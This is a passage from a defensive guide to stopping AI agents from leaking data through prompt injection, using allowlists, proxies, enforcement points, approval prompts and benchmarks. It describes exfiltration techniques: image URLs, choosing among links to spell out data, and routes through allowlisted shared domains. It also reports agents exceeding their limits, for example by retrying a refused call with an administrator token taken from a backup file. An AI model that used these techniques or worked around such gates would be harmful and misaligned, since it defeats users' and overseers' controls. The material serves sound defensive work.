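PromptArmor presents this as a risk in the product's design and reports no fix from Microsoft. PromptArmor says administrators can block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Users can then view the affected files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in the Word and Excel apps.

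### Lists of allowed recipients and sites

An allowlist names the permitted destinations, and code blocks all others. For the bookkeeper's task, the email allowlist needs only the billing contact's address, which must come from a source authorised to supply it. The code should apply the list to every field that can add a recipient, including CC and BCC fields and calendar invitations. The Cowork case shows that a user's own address needs the same scrutiny as any other.

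A web allowlist usually contains domains. Developers using Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* can set one with `allowed_domains`. An entry for `example.com` also covers every subdomain, such as `docs.example.com`. If a hosting company lets customers create their own subdomains, one entry for its domain can allow thousands of unrelated sites. Anthropic also warns that a letter from another alphabet can look identical to a Latin one, so a reviewer might approve a look-alike domain.

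### A network proxy that denies by default

A list inside one tool doesn't restrict the others. An agent that can run code, for example, can open a connection without using the web fetch tool. The firm can close this gap with a proxy, a server that makes connections on the tools' behalf:

1. The firm runs the agent's tools in an isolated environment whose only network route leads to the proxy.
2. A tool asks the proxy to connect to a site. The proxy compares the full host name with the allowlist and refuses the connection if there is no match.
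3. The proxy looks up the site's numeric address itself. It refuses addresses inside the firm's own network, which could give the agent access to internal systems.
4. The proxy makes the connection. If the site redirects the tool to another URL, the request for that URL goes through the same checks.
5. The proxy records the host, the time and the amount of data sent.

Step 3 also prevents leaks through DNS lookups. The isolated environment has no access to DNS, and the proxy looks up only names that are already on the list. Otherwise, a lookup could carry data out before the proxy refused the connection.

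Step 4 matters because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough, since checking only the first domain would miss the final destination. EchoLeak would have got past even a check on every redirect, because the Teams service fetched the attacker's URL itself from Microsoft's servers, where a customer's proxy couldn't inspect the request.

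Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally read the host name but not the rest of the URL or the content. The firm can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, but then an attacker who compromised the proxy could read every password and document that passes through it.

The proxy protects only what runs behind it. The bookkeeper's browser and mail program have their own connections, so the agent's proxy wouldn't stop images from loading in her inbox.

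### Blocking remote images and previews

The program that displays the agent's output has to block those images. Microsoft did this for Bing Chat in May 2023 with a rule that generally stopped the browser from loading images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon closed a similar leak in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

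Messaging apps with link previews fetch a page as soon as someone posts its URL. PromptArmor found that the agent OpenClaw was exposed through these previews by default when people used it through Telegram. Slack lets an app turn off previews for the messages it posts (Willison, 2024).

The bookkeeper's email needs similar restrictions because, even with the correct recipient, planted text could get the agent to add a remote image whose address contains invoice details. If the billing contact's mail program loads the image, the details go to the stranger. Sending the message as plain text prevents this, though the contact could still click a link.

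Every version of a product needs the same protection. After OpenAI added a URL check to ChatGPT, Embrace The Red found that the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it.

### Checking the whole URL

A research agent can't work from a short list of domains. Anthropic and OpenAI both let such agents visit a much wider range of sites, but restrict which exact URLs they can fetch.

Anthropic's web fetch tool refuses any URL the model has made up. According to its documentation, it accepts URLs from the user's messages, from tools the developer runs, and from earlier searches and fetches. This limits leaks because a URL written before the agent opened Birch's invoice can't contain data from the invoice. Even fetching a URL from the stranger's ticket would reveal little more than that an agent had processed the ticket.

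Willison (2025) points out that many applications paste untrusted text into the user message. The tool would then accept URLs from that text as if the user had typed them. The argument about timing would fail if the pasted text came from software that had already combined an attacker's URL with private data.

OpenAI uses an independent list of public pages:

1. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, records the URLs it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
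2. Before an agent fetches a URL automatically, code checks whether the crawler has already recorded that exact URL.
3. If so, the agent can fetch the page, because a URL that was already public probably doesn't contain the user's data.
4. If not, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the link.

A related safeguard, Safe Url, is designed to detect when a request would send information from the conversation to a third party. It either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI also applies it to searches in its deep research tool.

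OpenAI limits its claim to leaks through the URL itself. A public page can still contain planted instructions, and the agent could still send data by email.

### Closing routes after the agent reads private data

A firm can also let an agent use the web freely until it accesses internal systems, and then block its external communication, as Meta describes. The block lasts for the rest of the session because the private data stays in the agent's context.

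Suppose Birch's ticket quotes an amount in euros. The agent could look up the exchange rate first. When it opened the invoice, the application would disable web access and allow only the email to the billing contact. The application could use confidentiality labels to make a similar decision for each piece of data, but a switch for the whole session is much easier to build.

The switch is less useful when the private document determines what to look up. If the amount in euros appears only in the invoice, the agent can't look up the exchange rate, because web access is off by the time it has read the invoice. The application could supply the rate from a fixed internal source or have a separate session fetch it.

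OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a stricter setting that applies regardless of what the agent has read. The setting limits web browsing to cached pages, restricts images, and turns off deep research and agent mode. ChatGPT also can't download files for analysis, although users can still upload them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that browsing from a cache sends no live requests to outside sites.

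Connected apps are the main gap in Lockdown Mode. On company-managed accounts, it doesn't turn them all off, so administrators have to choose which to allow. OpenAI advises them to enable write actions only if an attacker couldn't see the effect. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't leak, and the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Allowed sites that serve many customers

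A domain name identifies a site, but not which of its customers will receive the data. Willison describes several products whose lists of allowed sites left a route open:

| Product | Allowed destination | How an outsider could receive data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent | Anthropic's own API | The agent could upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account |
| Superhuman, an email app | `docs.google.com` | A Google Form on that domain would save data sent in a URL |
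| Antigravity, Google's coding tool | `webhook.site` | Anyone could create an address there and view the requests it received |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A domain that Salesforce had let expire | The researchers registered it and received the data |

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes the same upload route through Anthropic's API. The API is hard to remove from an allowlist because the agent may depend on it. The destination was legitimate, and only the credential in the request showed that the file would go to a stranger.

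The firm has to check the account as well as the domain. A proxy that decrypts traffic can remove any credential the agent supplies and insert the firm's own, so uploads can go only to the firm's account. For a document service, the firm can allow particular folders instead of the whole site.

Blocking uploads does not stop an agent from sending data out if it can still request pages. Google Forms accepted data in the URL of the same kind of request the agent makes to read a page.

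### How much a choice can leak

Even if the agent can't write a URL, it can leak information by choosing which URL to open. Suppose a stranger runs a site with two public pages and plants instructions for the agent to open one if Birch has an overdue invoice and the other if it doesn't. Both URLs pass the check, and the stranger's log shows which one the agent opened.

The limit for each request is the same as for a multiple-choice answer in FIDES, log₂ k bits for k URLs. If the agent makes r requests, the total leak L is limited to:

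L ≤ r × log₂ k

With 1,024 allowed URLs, each request conveys up to 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Requests convey the full 10 bits each only if the attacker can see every request in order and all URLs are equally likely to be chosen. Not making a request can also convey a little information, which this formula doesn't include.

The table shows the minimum number of requests for different kinds of data:

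| Data | Size | With 26 URLs | With 1,024 URLs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-digit invoice number | 20 bits | 5 requests | 2 requests |
| UK bank account number and sort code | 47 bits | 10 requests | 5 requests |
| Secret key | 256 bits | 55 requests | 26 requests |
| Letter of 2,000 characters at 8 bits each | 16,000 bits | 3,404 requests | 1,600 requests |

The attacker needs the URLs to be on the allowed list, which is not difficult. Embrace The Red notes that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 URLs in OpenAI's index, enough to give each letter and digit its own URL. An attacker could extend the code to thousands of pages.

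Ayush Paul used this kind of choice against Claude in 2026. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's chat version could fetch links it found in pages it had already fetched. Paul's site offered a link for each letter, and each page led to further links. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Each request revealed one letter, or at most 4.7 bits, but a name takes very few requests.

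Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It stopped the chat tool from following links found in fetched pages. This prevents an attacker from leading the model through a chain of linked pages, but the model could still leak information through its choice of search results.

### Rate limits and fixed destinations

Limiting the number of requests limits how much data an agent can leak. Five requests, each to one of 1,024 URLs, can reveal at most 50 bits through the choice of URLs, which is enough for Birch's bank details but far too little for the text of a letter. Anthropic's tool has a `max_uses` setting for this, but there is no limit by default.

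The limit has to apply across sessions. A task that runs every day and leaks 50 bits each time could leak a 256-bit key in six days. PromptArmor also warns about scheduled tasks because nobody is watching when they run.

Rate limits alone do little to prevent data leaks if the agent can write its own URLs. Anthropic's tool accepts URLs of up to 250 characters. If the agent could choose 200 of those characters from an alphabet of 64, each request could carry 200 × 6 = 1,200 bits, which is 120 times the 10 bits carried by a choice among 1,024 URLs. A firm therefore needs to restrict the URLs before it limits the number of requests.

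Embrace The Red suggests preventing repeat visits to the same URL, or answering them from a cache. An agent that leaks text by visiting 36 URLs, one for each letter and digit, could then no longer spell a word that uses a letter twice. It could leak at most log₂ 36! bits, about 138, in a session. With 1,024 URLs and only five requests, the restriction barely reduces how much the agent could leak.

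A fixed destination is more effective. If the agent can contact only one address, its choice of address reveals nothing, and the risk depends on who can read the messages. The billing contact may receive the wrong invoice, but the stranger receives nothing unless the message triggers another request. If the agent's action has a visible effect, the stranger may still learn something from its timing.

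### Which tasks are lost

| Control | Legitimate work it can prevent |
|---|---|
| Fixed recipient list | Sending Birch's invoice to the new auditor John named |
| Domain allowlist | Checking a supplier the firm hasn't used before |
| Only URLs that are already public | Opening an invoice behind a private link |
| No remote images | Showing a product photo or a chart from a website |
| Cached pages only | Looking up today's exchange rate |
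| No web access after private data | Researching a charge that appears on an invoice |
| Few requests | Comparing prices across dozens of sites |

Some useful links contain private information by design. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's home city, London. The site needs the city to show nearby cars, but the link also reveals where the user lives. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before opening any link to a site that has asked OpenAI not to catalogue it. OpenAI says frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking, so a strict check may be less effective when it interrupts ordinary browsing.

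Restricting outbound communication barely hinders the bookkeeper's original task, which needs one known recipient and no web access. It hinders the agent much more if she asks it to find a cheaper supplier for what Birch buys. A useful search has to include some of Birch's purchases, so the firm must decide how much of Birch's business to reveal to the search company and the sites the agent visits.

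## Enforcing decisions and handling refused calls

A check protects the firm only if every relevant call passes through it and the software then runs exactly what the check allowed. Both conditions are hard to meet with agents. The bookkeeper's agent might be able to reach the same invoice through an invoice tool, a database query or a script it has written, and a check on one route does not cover the others.

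### Where a check can run

| Place | Information it has | Calls that can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework, the program that runs the agent loop | The user's request, the context and each proposed tool call | Anything a tool or script does once it is running |
| Tool gateway, a server between agents and their tools | The actor, the tool and the parameter values, for every agent that uses it | Calls to tools that the agent can reach directly |
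| Tool server | The verified token and the record or file involved | Calls that reach the same data through another server |
| Database | The account, the query and the rows | Reads of data that someone has already copied elsewhere |
| Operating system | The process, its files and its network connections | Harmful requests sent over a connection it permits |

Checks further from the model are generally harder to avoid, but they have less information about the task. An operating system can block a connection to the mail server, but it can't determine whether the bookkeeper asked for the email. The framework has her request, but a script can make calls that bypass it. A firm therefore needs checks in several places. Task rules fit best in the framework or gateway, and tenant rules fit best in the tool server or database.

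The framework's information about who sent a message can also be wrong. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested an OpenClaw agent on a real server with live test accounts. All 15 of its group-chat attacks succeeded against each of the five models tested. The framework labelled messages from any group member as "user", the same label it gave to requests from the agent's owner. A task check that relied on this label would treat a stranger's message as the owner's request.

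### Why a shell defeats a list of tools

Suppose the firm gives the agent tools for tickets, invoices and email, and one for running Python to add up totals, but none for sharing folders. A Python program can still contact the file store directly to share a folder if it has a network route and a credential. The framework checks only the call to the Python tool, which is permitted.

Inspecting a command doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The paper also found that user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports it examined, often because people had switched off the review prompts.

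Users often grant this much power for convenience. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that among people who write permission rules for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, 5% allow any shell command. Another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which the report describes as essentially equivalent.

The firm has to confine the process itself. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary Linux controls. The agent ran without administrator rights, could write only to a small workspace, and could reach the network only through a proxy it couldn't reconfigure. Every program the agent started inherited these limits. Before each run, test programs tried to get round the limits, and the run didn't start if one failed.

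These controls left files readable, so they would stop a script from altering Cedar's ledger but not from reading it. The firm should keep Cedar's files, and any credentials the script doesn't need, out of the environment.

Confinement also hinders legitimate work. Davidovich and colleagues tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the policy forbids. The bookkeeper's agent can avoid most of these problems by having no shell, since a fixed function can add up totals.

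### One decision

The following pseudocode combines the checks from earlier sections:

```
decide_and_run(proposal, session):
    try:
        call = freeze(normalise(proposal))
        if changes_permissions(call):
            return refuse_and_notify_user(call)

        results = run_all([actor, tenant, task, values, outbound],
                          call, session)
        if any result is neither ALLOW nor ASK:
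            return refuse(call, results)
        if any result is ASK:
            return request_approval(call)

        append_to_log(call, results)
    on any error or timeout:
        return refuse(proposal, "a check did not finish")

    return run_if_unchanged(call)
```

`session` holds the verified token, the tenant, the task policy, the recorded source of each value and any approvals the user has given. The model can't write to any of it. `freeze` makes a private copy of the call and records the version of each file or record the call refers to. `run_if_unchanged` sends that copy to the tool, which refuses the call if any of those versions has changed.

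The code asks the user only about calls that no check has refused. The actor and tenant checks never return `ASK`, because the user can't approve what her own account doesn't allow. If she approves a call, the whole procedure runs again, and the check that returned `ASK` now finds a matching approval.

The system refuses a call when the check on it crashes, times out or returns an unexpected answer. Otherwise an attacker could get a call through by making the check fail, perhaps with an extremely long value. These refusals can also block legitimate work. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, built a gate that returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete and blocks those calls. Behind this gate, one agent finished 83.3% of its legitimate runs when the records were complete and 76.7% when parts were missing.

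### When a value changes after the check

Suppose the checks approve emailing an invoice to "contact 17", whose record holds Birch's billing address. If somebody changes the record before the mail tool looks the contact up again, the invoice goes to the new address. The check was correct, but the software ran a different call from the one approved, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

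The frozen call has to contain the address itself, or the version of the record that supplied it, not just the contact's number. Files need the same treatment, because a script can replace the contents of `invoice.pdf` without changing its name.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this fault across separate tool calls, where an agent checks something in one call and relies on the result in a later one. One remedy it tested combines the check and the action into a single tool, so there is no gap between calls. It also tested rewriting users' prompts and monitoring the agent's state. Together, these measures cut the share of runs with such a fault from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026).

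Browser agents can have the problem within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes pages that change between the agent's choice of what to click and the click itself. Checking the words "click this button" can't help if the button now does something else.

### PACE: deciding just before the effect

PACE, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, decides whether to allow a tool call just before the tool acts. They argue for waiting this long because of the reusable skills that an agent can install. Suppose a skill's code always sends an email, and a written description tells the model what to put in it. In one version the description gives a fixed template, and in another it tells the model to copy in a password. The code is identical, so reviewing it beforehand can't distinguish the two versions. Just before the email is sent, its actual contents are available to check.

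Each call goes through four phases:

1. Code freezes the call and lists the effects that the tool's schema declares. It refuses a call if the schema doesn't cover the operation or one of its parameters.
2. Code checks those effects against the authority in the user's authenticated request, including its purpose, resources, budget and expiry. It also checks whether untrusted or secret data could reach an unsafe effect.
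3. Code allows, blocks or restricts the call. It cancels the attempt if the records or the policy have changed since the check.
4. Code records what happened, for use in later decisions.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. Of 79 comparisons with other defences, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62, tied for lowest in 14 and did worse in three. On AgentDojo, its results against the most successful group of attacks were:

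| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, PACE | Utility, no defence | Utility, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.0% | 62.6% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% | 5.1% | 75.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100.0% | 8.1% | 73.8% | 72.1% |

PACE did much less well on an enhanced version of InjecAgent, another benchmark, where 30.8% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna.

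In a smaller test, an automated attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 targets. It succeeded on 21 without a defence and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, its true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11%. All of the targets were also outside the user's authority, and such attacks are the easiest for an authority check to recognise.

Li and colleagues report that PACE reduced utility by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. On the subset they used to test its parts, however, completion of AgentDyn tasks fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. By itself, the authority check blocked every AgentDojo attack in the subset while the agent completed 64.6% of tasks. The check on data paths also blocked them all, but completion fell to 13.6%.

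The tested version of PACE has its own time-of-check fault because it can repair a call after checking it, then run the repaired call without checking the new effects. The proofs cover a stricter version that checks the final call. The test for changed records also works only within one process, so it doesn't stop two servers from using the same single-use approval.

### Calls that change permissions

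Some calls change what later calls can do by granting access, changing roles, creating credentials, installing tools or editing the policy that the checks enforce. An unauthorised email does its damage once, but if the agent gives itself an administrator role, the actor check will allow calls it would previously have refused, and the role may remain after the task ends.

A tool result must therefore never start such a change, even when it appears to come from someone with authority. The attacks in LivePI included fabricated approval trails and fake notices of policy changes that temporarily allowed a forbidden action. One goal of the attacks was to turn off the server's firewall and automatic security updates. The enforcement point should look for approvals and policies only in its own records, which the agent can't edit.

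These calls also need separate treatment when there is no attacker. Anthropic describes a case where someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. A safety check caught the mismatch before the call ran.

Configuration files need protection for the same reason. A coding agent can usually write to the project folder, so it could edit a settings file there to loosen the rules for its next session. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code ignores attempts to turn on automatic approval through a project file. If a project file contains a setting to turn off permission prompts altogether, the session starts in manual mode. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a separate requirements file that includes the rule that Codex must run in a sandbox, a confined environment.

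Sometimes the agent does need another right. Suppose Birch's older invoices are in an archive it can't open. The request can return to the bookkeeper like this:

1. The enforcement point refuses the agent's call and records the right it would need.
2. The application shows her that right in its own window, along with who would receive it and for how long. Code takes these details from the frozen call and leaves out the model's explanation.
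3. If she agrees, she makes the change herself, using her own login. The agent has no tool that can operate this window.
4. The authorisation server issues a new token that covers the archive for this task alone. The agent's next call goes through every check again.

The firm could put the confirmation on her phone. A chat message isn't a trusted interface, as the LivePI group chats showed, and a web page isn't either if the agent controls the browser, because the agent could click the button itself.

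*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how Gemini CLI and Codex prompt the user to approve one specific extension of the agent's scope. A narrow request is easier to judge than a choice between the current limits and full access, but the decision still depends on the user.

### Asking a person

Hossain and colleagues give an example of a call that looks harmless by itself. A user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool and recipient are correct. Only someone who knows what the file contains and what the user asked for can see the problem.

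They recommend that an approval prompt show:

- the user's restriction in the original words
- the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's records
- the combined effect of this call and the steps before it
- the recorded events that support this description, including any gaps.

They tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Half of the requests were unsafe.

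| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact parameter values added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

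Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although they knew their job was to review them.

A command may also have effects that its text doesn't show. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a deployment command that the user had asked for also overwrote source code, and a database command also deleted three tables. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox and shows the approver what changed. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without this evidence. A trial run works for files, but a sandbox can't safely send an email as a test.

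An approval should cover one call, with its exact values fixed. If the bookkeeper approves an email to Birch's billing contact and the software stores this as permission to send email, the next planted instruction can trigger another email under that permission. The approval should also expire after one use or a short time, because the facts she relied on may change, for example if Birch replaces its billing contact.

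Approval rates suggest that many people don't read these prompts closely. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of them but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands were probably safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

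A controlled study by Anthropic gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for coding sessions and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users.

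Other results are less extreme but still poor. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40.3% to 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts. Policies they wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action. A firm should therefore save prompts for the few decisions that need a person, and should never rely on a prompt to stop an attack that a fixed rule could stop.

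### Asking a classifier

Some products now have a model review calls in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't receive tool results, where planted text would appear, or the agent's explanations, which might persuade it. The classifier therefore can't determine whether the agent found an identifier in a search or made it up.

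OpenAI's version for Codex reviews only calls that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 10,000 sampled actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer refused seven. Review doesn't change the sandbox or its network and file limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, so a reviewer's mistake affects only the calls it reviews.

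The published error rates come mostly from the developers:

| Approver | Test | Dangerous actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code users' stand-ins | 1,053 planted commands | 86.4% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The same 1,053 commands | 11.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
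| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |

Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, so it interrupts little legitimate work. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 0.7% figure covers three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues also included deletion and tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, although they considered many of those cases too minor to block.

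Independent testing may be less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the shared history. Task Shield relies on the same kind of judgement when it scores calls against the user's request. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect such reviewers to give firm guarantees.

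A classifier is clearly better than a tired person at catching obvious dangers in a long session. It works best when fixed checks have already narrowed down the calls it has to judge. LivePI's gate used fixed rules and sent doubtful calls to a person. In the test with GPT-5.3-Codex, the gate stopped every attack, and on ordinary work it held up nine of 899 calls. Zhao and colleagues wrote some of the rules for the resources those attacks targeted, so other attacks might get through.

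### After a refusal

An agent that gets only an error message may treat the refusal as a technical fault. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, agents met each limit as an ordinary failure, such as a refused connection. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked attempts. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong answer.

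Many of the agents' workarounds were legitimate, such as getting the same software from a permitted site. An agent needs enough information to distinguish a blocked route from a forbidden result. A refusal could read:

```
refused   permission change
reason    this agent cannot share folders
retry     no, by any route
next      continue the task without sharing
```

Code should build the refusal message from fixed phrases. If the message repeated values from the refused call, planted text could return to the context inside a trusted message. The message also shouldn't list permitted recipients or remaining limits, because those details would help a manipulated agent find a gap in the rules.

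Explaining a refusal helps the agent recover. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals. Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to bypass the block. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

After a refusal, persistent agents can try many other routes. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), one agent tried to use a forbidden function and was refused seven times. It reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The enforcement point should therefore count attempts at the same effect together, even if they use different tools or credentials. For permission changes, a second attempt is a good reason to end the task, because a legitimate task rarely requires one.

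The user should be told when the agent changes its approach. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, and the agent then continued another way. The person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

The log should contain, for every proposed call:

- the actor, tenant, task and time
- the frozen call, with the source of each sensitive value
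- the result of each check and the version of the policy
- any approval, with the exact prompt the user saw
- the outcome, including "unknown" if the tool never replied.

An unknown outcome needs its own entry because the email may have gone out, and a retry could send it twice. The log should be append-only, like PACE's. The agent shouldn't be able to write to it, and any secrets in it should be masked.

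The enforcement point has to log refused calls itself. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the seven refused attempts appeared in the gate's log but not in the service's, because the gate had stopped them before they reached the service. A firm that kept only its tool servers' logs would have no record of such attempts.

### The public-folder request, step by step

Birch's ticket asks for the files to go in a publicly shared folder. Suppose the model follows it and proposes this call:

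```
share_folder(folder="Birch/Invoices", access="public")
```

The enforcement point replaces the folder's name with its internal identifier and freezes the call. Sharing a folder grants access, so the code refuses the call as a permission change before the other checks run. If a developer had forgotten to put this tool in that class, the other checks would have given these results:

| Check | Result | Reason |
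|---|---|---|
| Actor | Refuse | The firm lets the bookkeeper share folders, but not the agent |
| Tenant | Allow | The folder belongs to Birch |
| Task | Refuse | She asked for one email and no sharing |
| Values | Refuse | The value "public" came only from the ticket |
| Outbound | Refuse | Anyone could open the folder |

The agent receives the refusal message and continues the task. It fetches the invoice, looks up the billing contact and sends the email, and each call passes the checks. The log links the refused call to the ticket the agent had read. The application's window shows the bookkeeper that the agent tried to share the folder, but it has no button to approve the call. If Birch wants a shared folder, she can set one up herself.

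Suppose the model tries again with a script that changes the folder's access settings. The call fails because the agent has no shell. Even with a shell, the script would have no credential for the file store and no network route to it. The enforcement point counts this as a second attempt at the same effect and ends the task before the email goes out. The bookkeeper can then read the ticket herself and start a new task with the invoice number typed in, so the agent never has to open the ticket.

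## How well the checks work in tests

The bookkeeper's ticket is an invented example. To measure how often these checks succeed, researchers run agents in simulated mailboxes, banks and shops, and plant attacks in the data the agents read. Designers of defences often report results on two such benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn.

### How the benchmarks pair tasks with attacks

Each benchmark has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks. An injection task consists of a goal for the attacker and a place to plant the text. As Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, explain, the benchmarks group tasks into suites by subject and pair every user task in a suite with every injection task. AgentDyn has 20 user tasks in each of its three suites. Its Shopping and GitHub suites have nine injection tasks each, and its Daily Life suite has ten:

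(20 × 9) + (20 × 9) + (20 × 10) = 560 attack runs

The agent also does each of the 60 user tasks with no attack present, and the share it completes is the benign utility. The other two measures, utility under attack and attack success rate, come from the 560 attack runs.

A high utility under attack doesn't show that a defence is working, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. For example, it can pay the user's bill and then pay the attacker too. Ma and colleagues, who designed ROPE, tested Qwen3-235B on AgentDyn with no defence. The agent completed the user's task in 57.6% of attack runs and the attacker's in 61.8%, so it must have done both in at least 19%.

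Code determines whether an attack succeeded, usually by inspecting the simulated accounts and files after the run, but it can be wrong. Ma and colleagues found three injection tasks in the two benchmarks that could record a success when the attack had changed nothing. One checked only the calls the agent proposed, so it counted an invitation that the defence had blocked. Another checked that a repository was gone, which was also true if the agent had transferred it to someone else at the user's request. Ma and colleagues rescored all three tasks for every defence they tested.

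### Why AgentDyn penalises strict defences

A defence can score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. An agent asked to pay the bill in a named file, for example, can plan both calls, reading the file and sending the money, before it sees any data.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
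|---|---|---|
| User tasks that need replanning | 6 of 97 | 60 of 60 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average tools available | 20 | 33 |
| Average applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Every AgentDyn task also contains at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to follow. For example, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the login might require a code from an email. A defence that ignores all instructions in tool results will fail these tasks.

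Li and colleagues ran existing defences with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success rate | Main reason for lost work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | |
| ProtectAI, a classifier that screens tool results | 0.0% | 0.9% | It mistakes helpful instructions for attacks |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | It removes tools that the agent turns out to need |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | It fixes the program before the agent reads anything |
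| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | Its permissions become less accurate with many tools, and the errors build up |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | It still depends on the first plan |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate is weak evidence of security here, because an agent that makes no progress on its tasks also rarely does what an attacker wants. The low rates for ProtectAI and Progent have the same problem.

Li and colleagues also instructed the benchmark's agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. This makes the runs comparable, but an agent gets no credit for pausing at a suspicious request, and the results don't show how much lost work a defence could recover by consulting the user.

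### SARA's results and their cost

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* compares SARA with ten other set-ups. These are some of its results for GPT-4o-mini on what it calls AgentDyn, with the average number of input tokens that each attack run used:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.01% | 54.58% | 16.07% | 19,740 |
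| CaMeL | 25.30% | 31.16% | 0.12% | 33,430 |
| MELON | 48.94% | 40.68% | 0.69% | 23,540 |
| AttriGuard | 47.04% | 46.16% | 1.02% | 36,620 |
| SARA | 56.03% | 54.92% | 0.17% | 43,610 |

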